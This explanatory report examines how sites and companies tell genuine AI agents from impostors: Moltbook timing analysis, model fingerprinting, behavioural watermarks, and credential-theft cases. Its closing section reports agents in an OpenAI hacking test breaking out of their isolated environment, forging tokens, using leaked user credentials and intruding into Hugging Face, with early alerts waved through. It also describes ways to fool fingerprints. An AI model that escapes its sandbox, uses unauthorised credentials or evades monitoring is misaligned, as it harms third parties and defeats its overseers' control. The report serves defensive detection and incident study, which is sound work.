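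The pattern is strong evidence of abuse but weaker evidence that the name was false. If criminals had directed the genuine agent to try stolen passwords, the marketplace's log could have looked the same. To show that the attackers had used the name falsely, Cequence would need evidence such as requests from outside the operator's published addresses, and Pogorelec does not mention any. The errors are ambiguous too, because a site that has started to block a visitor returns errors even when the password is right.

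Large numbers of logins can also come from account owners. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence, describing what appears to be the same case, traces the requests to home automation platforms, developers' tools and real users' AI assistants. Cequence (2026) adds that such agents often present valid credentials. Cequence still regarded the traffic as automated abuse, but many of the people behind it were apparently not impostors.

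In Pogorelec's second case, a genuine agent passed as a person. A new stream of automated traffic reached a large telecom carrier the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

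A browser update exposed this traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. If customers had updated at an even pace over the two weeks, only about 14% would have had the new version after 48 hours. People update at different times because each has to restart a browser on their own computer. A jump to 98% suggests that one operator controlled all the browsers and updated them together.

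This clue works only for a group of visits, and the carrier could see the jump only because something else had already separated this traffic from the customers' own. An employer that updated thousands of office computers over a weekend could cause a similar jump, but the timing of the launch and the rapid growth make an agent the better explanation here. The description fits Muse, which appears to websites as Chrome and whose sessions rose more than 30-fold in September according to Lagonsin, but Pogorelec does not name the agent.

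The update also gave no evidence of the agent's intentions. More than 270,000 of the agent's transactions scored as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, admitted only AI agents, which gave people a reason to pose as them. Security researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. People could therefore have written the posts from the forum's first days in which accounts discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Many commentators had taken these posts as a sign of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

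*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of each account's posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes an agent on a timer to check the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post at other times would make those intervals less regular.

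Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Here are three invented accounts:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts at every check | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Agent prompted by a person | 0.5, 0.2, 11, 1.3, 7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.07 |
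| Agent that skips some checks | 4, 4, 4, 28, 4 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 1.09 |

The first two accounts post equally often, but the second posts far less regularly. Dividing by the mean also lets us compare an agent on a four-hour timer with one on a twelve-hour timer.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days, but calculated the coefficient from posts alone. Only accounts with at least five posts were included, which left 9,838 agents (18%). Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

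| Coefficient | Li's classification | Share of the 9,838 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The autonomous group contains 1,510 accounts, less than 3% of all the agents in the data. Li also traced six widespread themes, including the consciousness claims and Crustafarianism, to the first account to post about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous by this measure, and Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories.

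The timing data are weak support for that conclusion. The third account in the first table ran on a perfect timer with no human involvement, but it would count as human-influenced because it had nothing to post for a day. More generally, if an agent posts at each check with probability p, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, and an agent must post at more than three-quarters of its checks to fall below 0.5. Many agents that nobody prompted could therefore have been left out of the autonomous class.

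Other measurements show that automated activity can be irregular. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active persistent agents on Moltbook and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one. The paper treats such short gaps as a clear sign of automation because people do not behave that way. It counted comments as well as posts, so its result doesn't directly contradict Li's figures. Kang and colleagues, the team behind MARK, ran their agents themselves and still found large differences in rhythm. ChatGPT's agent had the most variable gaps between requests, while Gemini's worked slowly but evenly.

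### The outage as a test

Li's main support for the method comes from the security breach, which forced Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. (Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart.) The restart cancelled every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as independent confirmation that irregular accounts had people behind them.

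The order in which the agents returned after the outage is weaker confirmation than it seems, because every agent needed its owner's help to return. The first accounts back belonged to attentive owners, who may have been prompting their agents by hand or may just have noticed the outage. Li's account of the order is also inconsistent. Li says in one place that the human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that the agents on timers resumed before human operators re-engaged.

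The outage may also have distorted the coefficient. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one gap of 44 hours for the shutdown, has a coefficient of 1.44, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. If it stayed in the data, any regular agent that posted both before and after the shutdown could look irregular because of that one gap. Such agents were probably common among the first to return, so part of the 87.7% could be an artefact.

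Li acknowledges that no one has labelled which posts people prompted, so the method has no known detection rate or false alarm rate. The other evidence doesn't validate the method either, because neither promotional wording nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts were significantly associated with timing. An experiment in which researchers prompted some agents and left others alone would be a much better test.

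Even a perfect version of the method would detect more than impersonation. A person who types a post and sends it with an agent's key is posing as an agent, but the same irregular timing can occur when a person tells an agent to write about consciousness, which is not impersonation because the agent does write the post.

Comparing accounts with each other gave clearer results. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of these accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together that often, so a single script or operator probably controlled all four. This doesn't settle whether a language model wrote the comments.

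### Choosing between signatures and conduct

Signatures would not have stopped people from posing as agents on Moltbook, because an owner who controls an agent's key can use it to produce a valid signature for a post typed by hand. A genuine shopping agent's signature is also valid when a thief has given the agent a stolen password, because Web Bot Auth authenticates the agent and not its user. A site could detect either case only from behaviour, which is also its only evidence when a visitor doesn't sign.

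Signatures are most useful when an impostor claims to be an agent that always signs its requests. The site can reject the claim at the first request, before the impostor has tried a password, and it needs no history of how the agent behaves. A genuine agent passes even if it behaves unusually. Behavioural checks can misjudge both genuine agents and people. According to Lagonsin, Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because it used techniques common among attackers, but none of the sessions had any link to an attack. Akamai found that its model mistook some people for agents because they had opened a page, clicked one link and left.

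Some impostors also do nothing unusual. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes an agent that browses products quickly and completes a checkout, which could be a customer's assistant or a fraud operation. A scraper that falsely uses an agent's name to read pages is equally hard to spot, since reading pages is most of what genuine agents do.

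False alarms are a smaller problem here than in the earlier example of a company with a million sessions, because false claims to an agent's name are more common than impostors were in that example. If 2.4% of the requests under an agent's name are false, as DataDome found for PerplexityBot, about 70% of the alarms from the example's monitor would be correct, instead of less than 1%.

A site can use both kinds of evidence and leave some decisions until after a visitor arrives. Pogorelec reports that Cequence advises saving extra verification and rate limits for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. A wrongly suspected agent can then still compare prices, while an impostor with a convincing name has to pass another check before it can move money.

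## Can behaviour show which model runs an agent?

A company might buy its HR agent from a vendor that advertises a leading model. If the vendor secretly switched to a cheaper model, the login records would look the same, so the company could judge only by the agent's text and actions.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the access comes from. They identified 17 such resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through Google's own service, but only about 37% through three popular resellers. Customers were getting worse performance than they had paid for, but possibly from the same model, because a reseller could also have changed the settings or cut answers short.

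### Asking the model

You can ask a model what it is, but a wrong answer is weak evidence of a substitution because models sometimes misidentify their own developer. Of the 41 models tested in *Just Ask* (2026), 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that made this mistake mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, probably because developers train their models partly on text from these companies' models.

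A model giving the right name is also weak evidence of its identity. Models that reason before answering seem to identify themselves more accurately. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four such models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. A dishonest vendor can also add a hidden instruction telling the substitute model what to answer.

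### Recognising a model by its answers

A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one model from others. An auditor sends the same prompts to known models and to the service under test, then finds the known model whose responses are most similar to the service's. LLMmap, an early fingerprinting method, used eight prompts to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

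Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to check eight advertised models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers best matched a different model. In a separate trial on services whose models they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, less than one false mismatch would be expected in 24 checks. However, four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Resellers would be unlikely to save money with such substitutions, so LLMmap may have confused some closely related models. A match can also mislead, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised name at all three resellers despite its poor medical results.

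Much simpler prompts can also identify a model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a coin flip, in four languages. For a typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time, and that answer differed between models.

Bruckner compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. For two distributions p and q with average m, it is

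JSD = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. Suppose the genuine model answers 47 in 70% of trials and 73 in the other 30%, while a substitute answers 47 in 20% and 73 in 80%. The average is 45% and 55%, and the divergence is about 0.19.

The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of prompt and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 short queries. A single answer is much less informative. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes an earlier test with 237 model instances, in which one query identified the right instance less than 70% of the time. Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning users cannot switch off, which limits the method's use on some of the most capable models.

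### Comparing a service with a reference

Model Equality Testing checks only whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, measures the difference, and tests whether chance could explain it. Bruckner reports that the method's developers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had published. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled trial, the test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

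A difference between the outputs doesn't show that the vendor has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change outputs through undocumented settings, such as the degree of randomness, penalties for repetition and default instructions. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model and found that in 10 pairs the outputs differed more than those of different models typically do. Some of these providers may have substituted another model, but others may only have used different settings.

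A vendor can also hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If the cheaper model handled 10% of requests in the random-number example, 47 would still come up 65% of the time, and the divergence would fall from 0.19 to about 0.002. *API-TAIL* therefore tests for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, rather than for a shift in the average. A weaker model can also be trained to reproduce a stronger one's fingerprint, using a method called GhostPrint that *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes.

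### Recognising a model by its actions

An agent's actions, as well as its answers, can help show which model runs it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that models which solve the same share of coding tasks can take different steps to solve them. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026, not the FP-Agent team) used such differences to build LIDAR, a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent. The harness runs on the customer's own machine and sends requests to the vendor's model, so the customer can record every command, file change and test result.

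LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

| Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The agent decides whether to test its work | The instructions require a test |
| Fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Tidy usernames and make them lower case | The tests agree with the instructions | One test wrongly requires capitals to stay |

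The tasks are easy, and only the way the agent handles them matters. On the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and finished. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before finishing, while MiniMax M3 ran the tests. After a temporary failure, one agent may retry while another looks for the cause. When a test contradicts the instructions, an agent may follow the instructions, satisfy the test or change the test.

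Each sample is one run through all six versions. Wang and colleagues reduced each sample to 272 numbers, of which 144 describe behaviour in particular versions and 128 describe averages and variation across all six. They collected 15 reference samples for each model in each harness. LIDAR then measures how far a new sample is from each model's reference samples, giving less weight to differences that also occur between runs of the same model.

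The first test covered 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in three command-line harnesses. In a second test, LIDAR had references for only 16 of the models and could return "unknown". Four of the other eight were used to tune it, and the remaining four served as the unknown models.

| Harness | Right model out of 24 | Best earlier method | Known model correctly named and accepted | Unknown model wrongly accepted |
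|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The first two columns of results are for cases where the vendor must be using one of the 24 models. A customer can't assume that, so the last two columns are a better guide to a real audit. In those, LIDAR would fail to confirm an honest vendor's model in about a quarter of checks. If one vendor in 20 used an unlisted substitute, and customers treated every failure to confirm as a sign of substitution, they would be right less than one time in five. A customer who gets an "unknown" result from LIDAR therefore has reason to run more checks, but not enough evidence to accuse the vendor.

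LIDAR relies on many habits to identify a model. The largest group of related features supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence in a typical correct identification, so changing one habit would not disguise a model. Wang and colleagues also tried to hide six models' identities by adding an instruction. Accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. Rewording the final answer made no difference.

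They did not test a model trained to imitate another model's working habits, or a vendor that recognises the six tasks and sends only those to the genuine model. The second trick looks easy because the tasks are public and never change. An auditor could make it harder by writing new tasks of the same kind, but would then have to collect new references.

### Mistaking the harness for the model

In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents using public records of their work and attributed unseen records to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. But each agent was a model together with its harness, and the harness accounts for some of this accuracy. For example, Claude 3.5 in a harness called Agentless took exactly 13 steps on average whether or not it solved the task, because Agentless fixes the procedure, so a classifier can recognise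 that agent without learning anything about Claude.

Oderinwale measured how far the agents' mixtures of actions differed, again using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A model and a smaller one trained on its recorded work | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

Moving a model to another harness changed its behaviour about as much as replacing it with another generation of the same family. A customer could therefore wrongly accuse a vendor of swapping the model when the vendor had only updated the harness. A strict harness could also make two models look alike, so the customer could miss a real swap. The first row is also a concern, because a vendor looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a small model trained on the advertised model's outputs.

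Wang and colleagues deal with this by collecting separate references for each harness. That works because the customer runs the harness. But when a vendor hosts an HR agent, the customer may not know which harness it uses, and LIDAR's accuracy through an unknown harness is untested.

### Adding a mark on purpose

A watermark is a secret pattern that an agent's owner adds to its behaviour, whereas a fingerprint occurs naturally. The owner can use the watermark to show later that a record of actions came from that agent. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that slightly changes how likely the agent is to choose each permitted action.

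At each step, the harness works out how likely the model is to choose each action. It then uses a secret key to split the actions into two groups of roughly equal probability. The owner's identification number determines which group the harness makes more likely. The harness logs the original probabilities and the chosen action, but not the groups.

In an invented step for the HR agent, the harness multiplies the probabilities of the favoured group by 3, divides the others by 3, and rescales them all to add up to 1.

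| Action | Group | Usual probability | If the key favours group 1 | If the key favours group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Send email | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Read payroll | 2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Read directory | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The agent is nine times as likely to read the calendar when group 1 is favoured as when group 2 is. A single choice is weak evidence, but the evidence builds up over many steps. Over 20 such steps, a marked agent would choose from the favoured group about 18 times. An unmarked agent would do so about ten times, and would reach 18 or more in only about one in 5,000 runs of 20 steps.

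The groups look random to anyone without the key. The verifier uses the key to reconstruct them and scores the logged choices, then repeats the calculation with at least 999 random keys. If the true key scores higher than nearly all the random keys, the verifier concludes that the record carries the owner's mark.

An attacker who watched the agent for long enough might still learn which actions it prefers in which situations, and forge a record with the same preferences. Rahaman and colleagues guard against this by mixing a new session number into the key, which changes the groups each session. In their test, an attacker studied 200 marked records and then rewrote 50 unmarked ones. One of the 50 forgeries passed with new session numbers, and 44 passed when the attacker could reuse old ones.

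In tests with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, on simulated household chores and online shopping, the verifier detected the mark in 47 of 50 household records and 17 of 30 shopping records. Shopping sessions had fewer steps that could carry the mark. When the verifier combined five records at a time, it identified the right owner in all 16 groups. It produced no false alarms on the unmarked records.

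The mark is easy to destroy. In attack tests on 50 household records, deleting 30% of the steps cut the number detected from 46 to 13, and removing the session number cut it to zero. The mark therefore helps most when the owner can trust the log.

### What the mark costs

Rahaman and colleagues limit how far the mark may change the odds at any step, but the limit is loose enough to allow the example above, where the favoured group's share rises from 50% to 90%. They report that the mark adds almost no delay, with each step taking 4.63 seconds instead of 4.62. But they give no figures for how often the agent still completes its task, and they say that small changes could add up over many steps.

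In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how task completion is affected by AgentMark-F, another watermark applied to the agent's choice of actions. They compared it with their own DASMark, which instead changes the wording of the short explanation the agent writes before each action. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over four ways of managing the agent's memory.

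| Tasks | No mark | AgentMark-F | DASMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 34.0% | 25.7% | 34.0% |
| Customer records | 13.5% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Retail support | 65.6% | 38.8% | 71.3% |

With only 40 retail tasks, differences of about six points may be chance, since DASMark is unlikely to have made the retail agent better. AgentMark-F's drop of 27 points is too large to dismiss as chance. Zhong and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, but *LoRo-Mark* (2026) also found that existing agent watermarks reduced performance to varying degrees, though its developers have a rival method to promote too. These results don't show how Rahaman and colleagues' mark affects performance, so an owner should measure that before using the mark on real work.

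AgentMark-F also depends heavily on its log. The verifier recovered every bit of the hidden identification number when it had the original probabilities, but between 12% and 71% of the bits when it had to estimate those probabilities afterwards.

The vendor adds the watermark and could add the same mark to a cheaper model's actions, so a watermark doesn't solve the HR customer's problem. Like a signature, it shows that somebody used the key. Unlike a signature, it is part of the choice of actions, so it can survive when somebody copies a log without its signatures. It might also help against a thief who has the agent's token but not its watermark key, since the thief's actions would lack the mark. Rahaman and colleagues did not test that use, and their verifier would need probabilities that a thief has no reason to supply. The owner would also need those probabilities, which many commercial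 services do not provide.

### When the owner replaces the model

Often the owner changes the model openly, for example because a better one has come out, and keeps the agent's memory and instructions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether the agent then behaves as before. (This is a different team from the one that built MARK.)

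Kang and colleagues gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each agent then faced 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, and had to choose again after someone challenged its first answer. They also restarted each agent with nothing changed, to measure how much its behaviour varied on its own. With two further versions of the instructions and five repetitions, the experiment came to 5,760 runs.

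After the challenge, the agent chose a permitted option 97.1% of the time with Gemma 4, 94.5% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 93.8% with GLM 5.3 Flash. Restarting the same model changed these rates by at most 0.8 percentage points. The differences between models were statistically significant, except between DeepSeek and GLM.

The evidence for a change is fairly weak. The confidence interval for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points, so it barely excludes zero, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if the differences are real, a monitor would need to see about 300 such decisions to detect a switch from Gemma to GLM 90% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. The order of an agent's actions would probably reveal the switch sooner, as it did in LIDAR.

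The agents' promises did not predict whether they would follow the rules. Before each dilemma, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between rules and pressure. Another model rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules, including those from agents that went on to break them. The shared description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no significant difference to the other two models. Adding an instruction to stay true to the agent's established identity had no significant effect on any model.

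### Impostor, upgrade or ordinary variation?

Restarting an unchanged agent shows how much its behaviour normally varies. If the HR agent's behaviour changes by more than that, something has probably happened to it, but the size of the change doesn't show what. An announced upgrade and a secret substitution can involve the same two models and leave the same traces. Only the owner's records can show whether the owner agreed to the change.

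*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* discusses services whose behaviour changes even though the provider considers the model unchanged. The customer's agent then behaves differently, but there is no replacement to detect and no announcement to check the change against.

The right profile depends on what the defender wants to know. To check whether a vendor is supplying the advertised model, the customer needs a profile of that model in a particular harness. To detect a thief using the HR agent's token, the company needs a profile of the agent as it currently runs. That profile goes out of date whenever the agent's model, harness, instructions or memory changes.

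Limits based on the agent's job can stay in place through every model upgrade. The HR agent has no reason to copy source code whichever model it uses, so that alarm remains useful. How often the agent checks its work or retries after an error depends on the model and harness, so the company has to measure these habits again for each change. If it runs the new model on the same test tasks several times before the switch, it will have a profile ready on the first day, when it could otherwise mistake an impostor's strange behaviour for an effect of the upgrade.

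## How does misuse of an agent's credentials show up in its activity?

When an agent is involved, a login record can identify the wrong actor in two ways. An outsider may use the agent's credential, like the thief with the HR agent's token, so the outsider's activity appears under the agent's name. Or an agent may use a credential that nobody gave it for its task, and its activity may then appear under the name of a person or service.

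In both cases the login succeeds, so the defender has to notice something odd about where the requests come from or what they do. Identity compromise was behind 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, which also describes thieves using stolen third-party tokens to silently copy large amounts of data.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

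Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams. Many businesses connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets a business give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program gets an access token, which usually expires soon, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

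In August 2025 a thief used Drift's tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thief got the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's development platform, according to a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Most of the public information about the thief's activity comes from Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

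| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's development platform and steal the tokens |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens on Salesforce |
| 9 August | The thief reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Latest known use on Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
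| 28 August | Google warns that tokens for Drift's other connections are also at risk |

The thief impersonated the chat agent using only stolen tokens. Larsen and colleagues describe no attempt to trick the agent, and the thief didn't exploit a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform.

### What the logs contained

Much of the activity would have looked normal. The tokens were valid, and they belonged to an application that each company had approved. The thief read customer accounts and support cases, which an integration like Drift might do every day. But Larsen and colleagues also list traces that a company could search for:

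| Trace | What the thief's requests contained | How telling it is |
|---|---|---|
| Client software | The names "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" and "Salesforce-CLI", and two common Python libraries | Strong for the two names if Drift never uses them, weak for the libraries |
| Network address | 18 Tor exit nodes and two rented cloud servers | Very strong for Tor, weaker for the cloud servers |
| Type of query | Counts of all accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases | Fairly strong |
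| Volume | Up to 10,000 support cases in one query | Depends on how much Drift normally reads |
| Clean-up | Deleted query jobs | Strong if Drift never deletes them |

Tor is a network that hides where its users are by relaying their traffic through other computers, the last of which is called an exit node. A sales tool has no obvious need for Tor. Connections from cloud servers are weaker evidence of misuse because many legitimate integrations run on them.

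The counting queries are informative because an integration that does the same job every day seldom needs to know how many records a company has, while someone who has just arrived and is deciding what to copy does. Data volume alone would have been less reliable, since one of the thief's queries was limited to the 20 active users who had logged in most recently.

As an invented example, suppose one company's log holds 100,000 earlier requests from Drift, of which 30,000 read support cases, 20 counted all the rows in a table and none came through Tor. With a pseudocount of 0.01, the surprise measure from earlier gives about 1.2 for reading a case, 8.5 for counting a table's rows and 16.1 for connecting through Tor. A monitor that recorded only which tables Drift read would have given most requests in the theft a low score, but one that also recorded addresses could have raised an alert at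 the first request through Tor.

A company that knew the addresses of Drift's own servers could refuse requests under Drift's name from anywhere else, so it might not need a statistical profile for this.

The thief could have made detection harder by copying the name of Drift's own client software and renting an ordinary server for a few dollars instead of using Tor. A company would then have had only the queries and their volume as evidence.

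Salesforce and Salesloft were better placed to detect the misuse than any one customer, because they could see the same client using many companies' tokens, while each customer would see only one unusual client. Drift's own servers normally use many companies' tokens too, but a new address that suddenly uses hundreds of them is hard to explain innocently.

Salesforce's logs could not record the thief's most incriminating behaviour, because it took place after the data had left Salesforce. The thief searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests. Any later misuse of those secrets would appear in other systems, under other names, and revoking Drift's tokens would not stop it.

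### Who noticed, and how late

Larsen and colleagues don't say who noticed the theft first or which trace revealed it. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected organisations, which suggests that at least some had not noticed it themselves.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens 12 days after the first known misuse. That is close to the 2025 median of 14 days for intruders to go undetected, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The median was 11 days the year before. However, the last known queries were on 18 August, two days before the revocation, so the thief may already have finished.

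The delay is longer if we count from the theft of the tokens, at least seven weeks before anyone revoked them. Customers could not have detected the theft from Drift's behaviour until the tokens were used, because an unused token produces no activity, so only Salesloft had a chance to notice it before then.

The response also took time to cover everything the thief could access. The thief had used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August, but Google did not announce until 28 August that it had revoked them. A company with one integration with a vendor may find it hard to tell how many separate tokens the vendor holds.

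### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider was directing them. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents worked in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software from an internal package store.

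According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited flaws in the package store to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to their tests and looked for them. Many of the tests may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 included 93% of the tests that agents discussed with one another.

Credentials played a part at nearly every stage, and the agents got them in different ways:

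| Credential | How the agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login for the package store | OpenAI supplied it for downloading software | A place to leave messages for other agents |
| Administrator access to the package store | They exploited flaws, and later forged tokens with a stolen signing key | New accounts and the ability to run commands |
| 14 Hugging Face users' tokens | They found them in a public dataset | Write access to Hugging Face in those users' names |
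| Hugging Face's internal credentials | They took them from servers they had broken into | Cloud systems, the company's private network and its source code |

The agents were entitled to use the shared login, so they could leave messages with it without breaking in. A permissions check would have found nothing wrong, but a behavioural profile might have flagged the uploads, because an agent that only needs to download packages has no reason to upload files. The first known upload was on 20 April, almost three months before the intrusion.

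The users' tokens are the clearest example of impersonation, because an agent that acts on Hugging Face with somebody's token appears there as that person. Publishing a dataset is a normal use of a Hugging Face account, so publishing a malicious one doesn't stand out as a type of activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) starts its description of the intrusion with a malicious dataset and doesn't mention the exposed tokens, so the misuse of those accounts apparently didn't reveal the intrusion.

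Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and it says that the correlation between signals flagged the compromise. It doesn't say which signals, but the agents did leave some unusual ones. For example, a script they had planted on Hugging Face's servers fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. These servers process datasets, so they would normally fetch data from one, but not at such short, regular intervals.

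The agents first ran their own commands on a server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

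Hugging Face concluded from the behaviour in more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but this evidence didn't show whose agents they were. On 16 July the company still didn't know which model was involved, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and a freely downloadable one.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on three occasions, the first of them two weeks before the intrusion.

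| Date | What set off the alert | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, which checks many machines for services that accept connections | Linked it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store had stopped working | Found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the store, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests by roles belonging to the package store | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

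The June alert came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access, so detection was not the problem. The responders also worked out that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But scanning for open ports is expected in a hacking test. If attacks are part of an agent's normal work, responders need to know whether the target belongs to the test, and they can't tell that from an anomaly score for scanning. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

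The unauthorised administrator accounts were nine days old by the second alert. An outage caused by the volume of agent activity drew attention to them, and a less active intruder might have kept the accounts for longer. Responders removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw the agents had used, but the agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI found out what its agents had done at Hugging Face while investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package store.

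Both companies realised something was wrong because of unusual behaviour, but they connected the two investigations by comparing credentials, an account and a machine's name. They made this connection ten days after the agents had found the 14 tokens, while in the Drift theft the tokens lasted 12 days.

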